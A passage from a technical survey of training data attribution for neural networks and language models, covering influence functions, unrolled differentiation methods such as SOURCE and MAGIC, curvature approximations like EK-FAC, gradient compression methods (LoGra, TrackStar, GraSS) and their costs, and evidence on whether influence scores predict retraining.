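The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the gradients. Dividing by the length of the document's gradient can completely change how documents rank for a query, while dividing by the length of the query's gradient has no effect on the ranking because that length is the same for every document.

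In the four-document model, A and C both have a cosine of 0.71 with the query, and B and D have −0.71. A and C also have equal leave-one-out effects, but the two measures agree partly by luck. A fifth document with input (1, 0) and target 1.01 would have a gradient of only (−0.01, 0), because the model already predicts 1. Its cosine would still be 0.71, even though extra weight on this document would hardly move the parameters.

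The length of a gradient can also cause problems. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training examples, which have long gradients, scored strongly for many different queries. They filtered these examples out to see a clearer pattern. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, reduces the problem without a filter, but it also treats a document the model has already learned like one it hasn't.

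### From gradient descent to the inverse Hessian

The gradient product and the influence score are two ends of the same calculation. Start with a model at the minimum $\hat\theta$ of the average training loss. Give document $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and continue gradient descent on all the documents. Let $g=\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$, and let $\Delta_k$ be how far the parameters have moved after $k$ steps. The average gradient is zero at the minimum and about $H\Delta_k$ a short distance away, so the next step gives

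$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k-\eta\,(H\Delta_k+\varepsilon g)=(I-\eta H)\,\Delta_k-\eta\varepsilon g$$

Each step adds a new push of $-\eta\varepsilon g$. It also multiplies the earlier movement by $I-\eta H$, because the training documents as a whole pull the parameters back towards the minimum. Since $\Delta_0=0$, the total after $K$ steps is

$$\Delta_K=-\varepsilon\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta\,(I-\eta H)^k\right]g$$

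The term with exponent $k$ is what remains of a push after $k$ further steps. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the sum in brackets is a geometric series equal to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}$$

If $\eta\sigma$ is between 0 and 2, the power shrinks to zero as $K$ grows and the sum approaches $1/\sigma$. When this holds in every direction, the whole sum approaches $H^{-1}$. The parameters then move by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, the change Koh and Liang derived by comparing two minima, without considering training steps. For $K=1$ the sum is $\eta I$, which gives the learning rate times the gradient product.

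*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) contains a general theorem of this kind, which also covers training settings other than document weights. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) points out that the loss doesn't have to be quadratic. The derivative concerns an infinitesimal change, so it uses the Hessian at the minimum for every step.

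In the four-document model with $\eta=0.5$, the scores grow as follows. B and D have the same values with a minus sign.

| Steps | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 |

Along the first parameter, where the curvature is 0.5, each step keeps 75% of the earlier movement, so A's score has almost levelled off after ten steps. Along the second parameter, each step keeps about 94%, so C's score goes on rising for dozens of steps. Plain gradient products, added up over ten steps at the same point, would give 5 for A and 1.25 for C. With more steps, both sums would keep growing and their ratio would stay at four to one.

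The gradient product describes the effect of a single training step, while the influence function describes the effect once training has converged. Most real fine-tuning probably falls somewhere in between, with the parameters settled along directions where the loss curves steeply but still moving along the flat ones.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same series to show that damping, usually a numerical fix tuned by hand, can also stand for a training run that stopped early. The sum over $K$ steps behaves much like $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, so the damping of 0.125 in the earlier example corresponds to 16 steps at $\eta=0.5$. After 16 steps, A scores 1.98 and C 1.29, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 1.6 for the damped scores.

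### Training a finished model further

Someone who downloads an open model may have its training data but no checkpoints and no practical way to rerun the training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the final parameters alone don't reveal what a document contributed, so attribution in this case has to measure how sensitive the final model is to that document instead.

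Their standard is *further training*, which continues from the final parameters twice, once on all the data and once without the document, and compares the query's loss at the end of the two runs. The comparison removes the effect of the extra training itself, which matters because few networks have reached a minimum of the training loss. Averaging over many random orders of the data removes much of the noise.

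Wei and colleagues derive the standard scores as approximations to this procedure. Suppose further training minimises a linear approximation of the total loss, $G^\top\Delta$, plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ that keeps the parameter change $\Delta$ small. Here $G$ is the sum of all the documents' gradients. The minimum is at $\Delta=-G/\lambda$, and leaving out $z$ shifts it by $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)/\lambda$, which raises the query's loss by the gradient product divided by $\lambda$. Including the curvature of the loss gives the damped influence function instead, with an extra term for models that haven't converged, which existing methods drop. The derivation doesn't require a convex loss or a true minimum.

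They tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 and on a BERT model that classifies sentence sentiment. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random orders. Early in further training, the gradient product agreed with the measured effects about as well as any method, but its agreement then declined. Most influence-function methods held steady or improved, but none reached the product's early peak. The product also generally did better than cosine similarity, which fits the derivation, since the derivation doesn't require dividing by the gradients' lengths.

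The series explains part of this pattern. In the four-document model, as the number of steps increases from one to fifty, the cosine similarity with the $K$-step scores falls from 1 to 0.87 for the gradient products and rises from 0.86 to almost 1 for the influence scores. But the series doesn't explain why influence functions never did very well in the experiments. The runs may have been too short, or the approximations to the curvature too rough. Scores from DataInf, a low-compute approximation to the influence function, typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the gradient products.

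All the results for images and text were poor. Wei and colleagues concede that on these data the scores may not resemble further training at all.

### Following the actual training run

The series assumes that the model is already at a minimum. Real training starts elsewhere, and the gradients and curvature change as it goes on. *Unrolled differentiation* deals with this by taking the derivative through every step that training actually took. Let $T$ be the total number of steps. If a document has extra weight $\varepsilon$ in step $t$, the final parameters change by about

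$$-\varepsilon\,\eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the document's gradient at that step and $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $s$. (If the batch has several documents, divide by their number.) This has the same form as a term in the series, but each factor now comes from a particular moment in training.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this derivative to estimate how removing data shifts the whole distribution of trained models. They compute it for several training runs and use it to adjust each run's final parameters, which gives approximate samples of retrained models without retraining.

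The calculation is difficult because storing the parameters from every step takes a lot of memory. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of nobody who had done it exactly on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

**SOURCE**, the method that Bae and colleagues introduce, divides training into a few segments. Within each segment it treats the average gradient $\bar g$, the average Hessian $\bar H$ and the learning rate as constant. A segment of $K$ steps then contributes

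$$\big(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g$$

which is the sum over $K$ steps again, with an exponential standing in for the power. Every later segment multiplies this by its own factor $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$. The factor is close to zero in steep directions, where later training erases the earlier movement, and close to one in flat directions, where the movement survives.

Suppose the four-document model has reached its minimum and then trains for ten more steps at $\eta=0.5$ on other documents with the same curvature. About 6% of A's effect on the parameters remains, compared with 52% of C's. If the query's gradient stays the same, A's score falls from 2 to 0.11 and C's falls from 2 to 1.05. An influence function calculated from the pooled data cannot represent the order of the two stages.

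Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments. They approximated the Hessians layer by layer with EK-FAC, so that storing and inverting them takes little memory and computation even for a large network. Processing all the segments takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation.

On models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task when each method used a single training run. When the methods averaged over ten runs, SOURCE scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest when training stopped after only three epochs or switched from one dataset to another. In those cases, SOURCE with one run typically did better than the other methods with ten. None of the methods predicted the effect of removing a single document well.

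**MAGIC** (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops the approximations and calculates the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of every training document, through the whole run. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final step and works backwards. At each step, it reloads the parameters, the optimiser's state and the batch, calculates how each document's weight in that step affected the result, and carries the derivative back to the previous step. To save memory, it stores only a few states, roughly the logarithm of the number of steps, and reruns parts of training to recover the others.

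Most methods predict the average result over many random training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predict how a particular model would have turned out with different training data. This removes the randomness that otherwise limits the linear datamodeling score.

For an image classifier trained without random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss. Its accuracy declined when as much as 20% of the data was removed, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the derivative at the full dataset.

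Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what the methods are meant to predict. Bae and colleagues average over training runs because the effect of removing a document from one run can be noisy and idiosyncratic. MAGIC follows a single run exactly, so it captures that run's idiosyncrasies, which the other methods can't. Ilyas and Engstrom answer that a method that predicts individual runs can also predict the average if it is repeated for several seeds, but a method that predicts only the average can't predict individual runs.

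Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a hundred queries would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. For a small model trained on CIFAR-10, one query takes about 15 minutes on a single processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But a single query on a model like Olmo 3 would occupy the processors used in pretraining for roughly 140 to 235 days.

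MAGIC also needs training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the documents' weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training set-ups don't meet this condition, and finding a variant that does can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

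### Allowing for the Adam optimiser

Engineers usually train language models with *Adam*, or with *AdamW*, a variant that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and calculates every parameter's step from both. If $m$ and $v$ are the averages before the step, then the update direction for a document $z$ is, apart from a minus sign and a correction for early steps,

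$$\Gamma(z)=\frac{\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\nabla\ell(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\nabla\ell(z,\theta)^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and all operations are entry by entry. A parameter whose gradients are always small can therefore move as far as one whose gradients are large. A product of raw gradients misses this.

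Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, replaced the document's gradient with Adam's update. Given a handful of examples of a skill, they wanted to choose the most useful 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers to train on. TracIn's formula suits this purpose because, as Garima and colleagues point out, it can also estimate what a document outside the training set would have done at each checkpoint if training had included it.

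LESS works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. This warm-up supplies Adam's running averages, which would otherwise depend on the data still to be chosen.
2. At each checkpoint, compute $\Gamma$ for every document in the pool. Compress it to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves products between vectors. Store the results for reuse with other target skills.
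3. Average the gradients of the examples for each subtask, compress them in the same way, and compare them with the stored updates. A document's score is the sum over checkpoints of the learning rate times the cosine similarity. If there are several subtasks, the highest score counts.
4. Train the final model, which can be larger than the one used for scoring, on the top 5% of documents.

The cosine similarity in the third step corrects for answer length. A document's gradient is the average of the gradients of its answer's tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that it tends to be smaller for longer answers. Selecting documents by dot product therefore favoured short answers, and the models trained on those selections did markedly worse.

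Training on the selected 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool. That supports LESS as a way of choosing data, but a selection can be good even if the estimates for individual documents are inaccurate. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that the selections favoured documents in the target's answer format.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much the optimiser matters to the accuracy of methods that follow the training run. They removed a document from a single step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and compared the actual change in loss with the change each method predicted. An earlier method treats every step as plain gradient descent. Their own version also follows AdamW's running averages, so it can track how a change in one gradient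 affects all later steps. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
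| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser in the calculation improved the estimates everywhere, but the learning rate mattered just as much. Larger steps move the parameters further from where the linear approximation holds. The resulting errors build up over the rest of the run, so the estimates were nearly perfect for documents in the last few steps and much worse for documents early in training. Random variation in the hardware's arithmetic added little error.

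These correlations aren't comparable with MAGIC's higher figure of 0.96, because Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data at a time, while Deng and colleagues removed one document from one step. Both methods rely on a first derivative, but Ilyas and Engstrom also chose smooth training set-ups and calculated the derivative exactly. Deng and colleagues didn't include MAGIC in their analysis, so it is hard to tell how much each difference matters.

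Looking further ahead isn't always better, because the errors build up. Deng and colleagues tested this by choosing documents during training according to their estimated effect $K$ steps later, where $K=0$ is a one-step comparison of the query's gradient with the AdamW update. Data chosen with $K$ between 2 and 10 worked as well as or better than data chosen by following the entire run. For a small network trained on MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

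## How can influence be computed for a model with billions of parameters?

Computing the influence score requires the inverse of the Hessian and a gradient for every document. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, both are too large for ordinary storage systems. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so its 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries would take up 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. One document's gradient has 8 billion entries and takes up 16 gigabytes. The gradients for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take up almost 6 million terabytes.

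Instead of storing the gradients, we could recompute them for each new query. But Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that recomputing them takes about as much computation as a full pass of training over the data.

### Approximating the curvature

Koh and Liang's stochastic method never builds the Hessian, but it repeats thousands of steps for every query. Martens and Grosse introduced *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 to speed up training. It instead fits a compact approximation of the Hessian once and reuses it for every query.

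K-FAC exploits the structure of a linear layer's gradient. Let the layer's parameters form a matrix with $P$ rows, one per output, and $M$ columns, one per input. As before, $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. The gradient for the whole document is

$$G=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^\top$$

Each term is an *outer product*, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th entry of $g_t$ times the $j$-th entry of $a_t$. K-FAC uses this to simplify the curvature in three steps:

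1. Replace the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has negative curvature. For a language model, it equals the average outer product of the flattened gradient with itself, provided that the "correct" next tokens are random draws from the model's own predictions.
2. Ignore the curvature between layers, so that each layer has its own separate matrix.
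3. Within a layer, treat the inputs as statistically independent of the output gradients. The average of a product then becomes a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

The *Kronecker product* $A\otimes S$ is the matrix formed by replacing each entry of $A$ with that entry times $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so correcting a gradient $G$ for curvature only requires computing $S^{-1}GA^{-1}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means inverting two matrices with 4,096 rows each instead of one with 16.8 million rows.

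The independence assumption fails when large inputs and large output gradients tend to occur together. In a simple example, each document has a single token, and we look at one input direction and one output direction. In half of the documents, the input and the output gradient both have a component of 2 along their directions, and in the rest both components are 0. The squared gradient along this pair of directions is 16 in half of the documents and 0 in the others, so the true curvature is the average, 8. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, both of which are 2, and gets 4. If large inputs and large output gradients never occurred in the same document, the true curvature would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4.

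*EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC), which George and colleagues published in 2018, measures these curvatures directly. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $S$, paired with an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$, defines one direction in the layer's parameters. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but replaces the product of the two eigenvalues with the average squared gradient along each direction:

$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i^\top G\,v_j)^2\big]$$

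This gives the correct values of 8 and 0 in the example. Damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to every $\Lambda_{ij}$. The table compares the storage for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| | Numbers to store | Space at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own parameters | 16.8 million | 67 megabytes |
| Full curvature matrix | 281 trillion | 1.1 petabytes |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | 134 megabytes |
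| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | 201 megabytes |

For a layer with an $M \times P$ weight matrix, EK-FAC needs $M/P+P/M+1$ times as much space as the weights themselves. That is 3 times for a square matrix and 5.25 times for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

### Scaling up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately and hold most of the parameters. For the largest models, they also split the curvature within each layer into blocks to save more memory.

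A language model's gradient is a sum over tokens, so the curvature depends on how the tokens' terms are related. With 512 tokens, the average square of the sum is 512 times that of one term if the terms are unrelated, but 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expected the tokens to reinforce each other more along some directions than others, such as those related to a text's topic. So although they fitted $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, they fitted the corrected eigenvalues to the complete sum.

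Once EK-FAC was fitted to a model, each query needed only a few matrix multiplications. The results were about as accurate as the stochastic method's and, over several queries, took far less time. Accuracy was measured against a local substitute for retraining, which penalises moving far from the trained model. The test therefore shows that EK-FAC approximates the damped formula well, but not that the formula predicts the effect of real retraining.

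Computing the documents' gradients was still a bottleneck. One solution was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a text-search score closely related to BM25, and compute gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query's words. This saves a lot of computation, but it can miss influential documents that share an idea with the query but few of its words.

**Query batching** avoids this bias. A document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so Grosse and colleagues computed it once, compared it with many queries and then discarded it. They had to keep all the queries' curvature-corrected gradients in memory, so they compressed them using low-rank approximations. Before the correction, the gradient matrix of a query with 30 tokens is a sum of 30 outer products, so its rank is at most 30. The correction removes this guarantee, but approximations of rank 32 still caused negligible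 error. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a rank-32 approximation takes 262,144 numbers, a 64th of the full matrix, so hundreds of queries fit in memory.

With this method they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Extrapolating from the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries, scanning 5 million unfiltered sequences would find at least ten as influential as the filter's top ten.

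Because EK-FAC treats the layers separately, an influence score is the sum of one contribution from each layer, and each layer's contribution is a sum over the document's tokens. The contributions of individual tokens are harder to interpret, because a layer's input at one token contains information from earlier tokens, and its output gradient contains information from later ones.

Query batching shares the computation among many queries, but the computation must be repeated for each new batch. Choe and colleagues estimated that using EK-FAC to score a billion tokens of text for 256 queries to Llama 3 8B, an open language model, would take 11,300 hours on an A100 processor.

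### Why random projection works

If gradients were small enough to store, one pass over the data would serve every future query. The standard way to shrink them is *random projection*. Draw a vector $r$ with one entry per parameter, each independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and replace every gradient $u$ with the single number $r\cdot u$. For two gradients $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r\cdot u)(r\cdot v)\big]=\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[r_ir_j]\,u_iv_j=\sum_i u_iv_i=u\cdot v$$

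because $\mathbb{E}[r_ir_j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. A single product is correct on average but extremely noisy. Averaging over $k$ random vectors reduces the typical error to about $\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt{k}$ when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. The error depends on $k$ but not on the number of parameters. With $k=4{,}096$, an estimated cosine similarity is typically off by about 0.016, and with $k=65{,}536$ by about 0.004. Similarities much smaller than that disappear in the noise.

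If $P$ is the matrix whose rows are the random vectors, the influence score becomes

$$(P\,\nabla\ell(q))^\top(PHP^\top)^{-1}(P\,\nabla\ell(z))$$

and the matrix to invert has only $k$ rows. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, note a gap in the theory here, because the guarantee for plain products doesn't fully carry over to products with a curvature correction.

Choe and colleagues offer a partial justification. Let $\sigma_i$ be the curvature along the Hessian's $i$-th eigenvector, and write the two gradients' components in that direction as $\sqrt{\sigma_i}\,c_i$ and $\sqrt{\sigma_i}\,c'_i$. The damped influence score is then

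$$\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i+\lambda}\,c_i\,c'_i$$

Directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ contribute almost nothing, so damping already discards much of the gradient. This is an argument for keeping the directions of highest curvature, which a random projection doesn't do. When Choe and colleagues projected onto those directions instead, accuracy improved for two image classifiers but not for GPT-2. They used random projection for their large language models.

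### Four ways to compress a gradient

**TRAK**, Park and colleagues' method, approximates the network near its final parameters by a linear model. For a classifier, the result is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. TRAK projects each of these gradients to a short vector $\phi$ and scores a document by

$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

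The rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training documents, so $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. A document counts for more when $p_z$, the probability that the model assigns to the document's correct label, is low. TRAK averages its estimates over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then shrinks the scores and sets the smallest to zero.

TRAK is hard to scale because its projection matrix becomes too large. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would need a 128-terabyte matrix. TRAK's software can avoid storing the matrix, but it still ran out of memory on the billion-parameter models they tried.

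**LoGra**, their alternative, projects the two ingredients of a layer's gradient before multiplying them:

$$\sum_t(P_g\,g_t)(P_a\,a_t)^\top=P_g\,G\,P_a^\top$$

If $P_a$ and $P_g$ each reduce 4,096 numbers to 64, the compressed gradient is a 64-by-64 matrix, and the full gradient never has to exist in memory. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte. Chang and colleagues point out that this compression is equivalent to a two-sided projection in the 2020 TracIn paper. The compressed gradients are also small enough to compute each layer's projected curvature directly, without K-FAC's independence assumption.

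In retraining tests on small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than TRAK or plain gradient products. For Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens, LoGra takes about 59 hours on one A100 to compute and store the gradients in a single pass. Comparing them with 256 queries then takes less than two hours, while EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours. At the prices Choe and colleagues quote, the computation costs about $250 with LoGra and $45,000 with EK-FAC. The stored gradients take up 3.5 terabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the text, and cost about $2.50 a day to keep.

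**TrackStar**, Chang and colleagues' method, combines several corrections in one vector per document:

$$\bar G(z)=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt V$, the optimiser's running estimate of each parameter's typical gradient size, stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. The two-sided projection $P$ reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ approximates the projected curvature, and the last step scales the gradient to unit length, so the score is a cosine similarity.

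$R$ also depends on the queries. Factual queries often share a template, such as "is located in the following country", so a search can return passages that resemble the template rather than passages related to the fact. Chang and colleagues therefore mix the curvature estimated from the training data with an estimate from the queries, giving the query estimate a weight of 90% or 99%. This reduces the effect of the roughly 1,000 directions that the queries share most strongly.

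Chang and colleagues scored methods by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked sentence stating the fact, so a perfect method scores 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only about 300 irrelevant candidates, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the drop to TRAK's lack of length normalisation and to the way it averages $1-p_z$ over a whole text instead of applying it token by token.

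At two bytes per number, TrackStar's vectors for all 365 million passages would take about 48 terabytes, compared with almost 6 million terabytes for the full gradients.

**GraSS**, from Hu and colleagues, speeds up the projection by discarding most of the gradient first. It keeps a random subset of the entries, then adds each one, with a random sign, to a random position in a shorter vector. A version for linear layers randomly selects, for example, 128 entries of the input and 128 of the output gradient. It multiplies every pair to get 16,384 numbers, then compresses these to 4,096.

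On GPT2-small, this version had a linear datamodeling score of 0.236, compared with 0.234 for LoGra, and took less than a third of the time to compress the gradients. Keeping 4,096 random entries per layer with no further projection did just as well, at 0.239. On a model that generates music, however, random entries alone scored 0.15, compared with 0.34 for GraSS and 0.40 for the slower projection from TRAK's software. Hu and colleagues say they have no theory of why random selection works as well as it does.

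Faster projection now saves only a little time overall. On Llama 3.1 8B, GraSS compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but the whole process of computing, compressing and saving them was only about 18% faster, because running the model took most of the time.

| Method | Stored for each document | Main losses |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with query batching | Nothing | Curvature between layers |
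| TRAK | One short vector per trained model, and a probability | Detail lost in projecting the whole gradient |
| LoGra | Typically 64 × 64 numbers per layer | Detail lost in projection, and curvature between layers |
| TrackStar | 65,536 numbers | The gradient's length, and much of what the queries have in common |
| GraSS | A vector of any chosen size | Most of the gradient's entries, before any projection |

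### Choosing layers instead of projecting

Random projection approximates the dot products of the full gradients, which is only desirable if the full gradient is the best guide to influence. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared it with using the gradients of a few well-chosen parts of the model. They took a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 988 instruction-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data, and had another language model paraphrase each pair. They then tested whether the cosine similarity between gradients could pick out the original from five candidates with similar wording.

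The full gradient found the original 99.3% of the time. A subset with less than 5% of the parameters, built by repeatedly adding whichever of the model's 113 parameter matrices helped most, reached 99.8%. In a harder version, where the fine-tuned model wrote its own answers to the paraphrased instructions, the full gradient scored 21.8% and the best subset about 36%, while guessing would give 20%. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly in the easier version, so its accuracy was limited by the full gradient rather than by the projection.

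The result is promising but probably overstates how well the subsets work, because Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the matrices by their accuracy on the same documents they used to report the result. In the easier version, the improvement amounts to about five documents. A curvature correction, which they did not use, might have reduced the noise from the less useful layers. Finding the source of a paraphrase is also a different task from predicting how the model would behave if it had not been trained on that source.

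Selecting the subset took about 4 hours, compared with more than 900 for the random projections. Much of that gap may be because the random projections worked on each matrix's full gradient instead of using LoGra's shortcut.

### Keeping gradients from training

All these methods compute the documents' gradients after training has finished, although training already computed the layer inputs and output gradients they need. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) intercepts these during LoRA fine-tuning, projects them as LoGra does, and saves a small compressed gradient for every document. It also accumulates the two K-FAC matrices for the projected gradients, so the curvature correction needs no extra pass over the data.

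Nautiyal compared how much Traceprop slows training with the slowdown from the fastest configuration of LogIX, Choe and colleagues' software for LoGra. Traceprop added 2.6% to training time and LogIX 10.7% on a model with 1 billion parameters, and 11.3% and 27.0% on one with 6.9 billion. On a transformer small enough to retrain many times, Traceprop and LogIX had practically equal linear datamodeling scores, at 0.641 and 0.639.

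On a sentiment task with a 160-million-parameter model, no method's results could be distinguished from noise. For finding mislabelled or deliberately planted examples, gradient attribution was no better than using the length of the gradient or the similarity of the model's internal representations. Traceprop has to run during training, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model. Because each saved gradient comes from the model as it was at that step, documents from different stages of training are not strictly comparable.

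### What a run costs now

Open-source libraries now handle most of the engineering. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, and supports storing gradients on disk and spreading the work over many machines.

dattri-LLM, from Liu and colleagues, saves work by choosing how to represent each layer's gradient. It can use either the full matrix or the separate inputs and output gradients, which contain the same information. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a 512-token document takes 4.2 million numbers in separate form and 16.8 million as a matrix. Above 2,048 tokens, the matrix is smaller. Liu and colleagues report an average of 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competing library. With four H200 processors, they computed gradient products, K-FAC and EK-FAC scores for a model with 110 billion parameters,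 although only on 512 short sequences.

In Hu and colleagues' measurements, GraSS processed 8,681 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, so a billion tokens would take about 32 hours. At that speed, processing a corpus as large as Olmo 3's pretraining mix for a model of that size would take roughly 190,000 processor-hours, or eight days on 1,024 processors. The run would cost about $380,000 at $2 per processor-hour, the approximate rate implied by Olmo 3's training budget. Storing the results would take about 500 terabytes with vectors the size of TrackStar's, or 21 petabytes with vectors the size LoGra used for Llama 3 8B.

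## Do influence scores predict what retraining would show?

Influence scores usually predict the result of retraining when a model's loss has a single minimum, as in penalised logistic regression. For neural networks, researchers who removed one document and retrained have mostly found that the scores agree poorly with the result. They disagree about whether the scores are wrong or a single retraining run is the wrong comparison.

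### Where the assumptions break

The influence formula assumes that training ended at the only minimum of the loss. But a large neural network often has more parameters than its training data can determine. Many sets of parameter values then fit the data equally well, and which one training reaches depends partly on where it started.

For example, if the four-document model is trained on only A and C, it fits both exactly at (2, 2) and predicts 4 for the query. Without A, nothing constrains the first parameter, so it stays at its starting value. Retraining from (0, 0) therefore lowers the prediction to 2, while continuing from (2, 2) leaves it at 4. The influence function also predicts no change, because the model fits A exactly, so A's gradient is zero. Even cutting A's weight by 99% would make no difference, since full training would still end at (2, 2). Retraining from (0, 0) changes the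 prediction only if A is removed completely, so a derivative with respect to A's weight misses the effect.

A second problem is that a Hessian with flat directions has no inverse. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes the result. Engineers also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, so some of the change seen after retraining comes from the extra training. Changing the random seed can also alter a network more than removing one document does.

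### The fragility experiments

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much these problems matter by comparing influence scores with retraining on increasingly large networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements so small that they could invert the exact Hessian. After 60,000 training steps, they removed one example and continued from the trained parameters for 7,500 more steps.

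For a network trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.97, compared with 0.51 without the penalty. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The loss also curved more steeply in deeper networks, which Basu and colleagues consider part of the explanation.

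They then tested standard image classifiers. For each network, they chose the test images with the highest and median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 training images that had the highest influence scores. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

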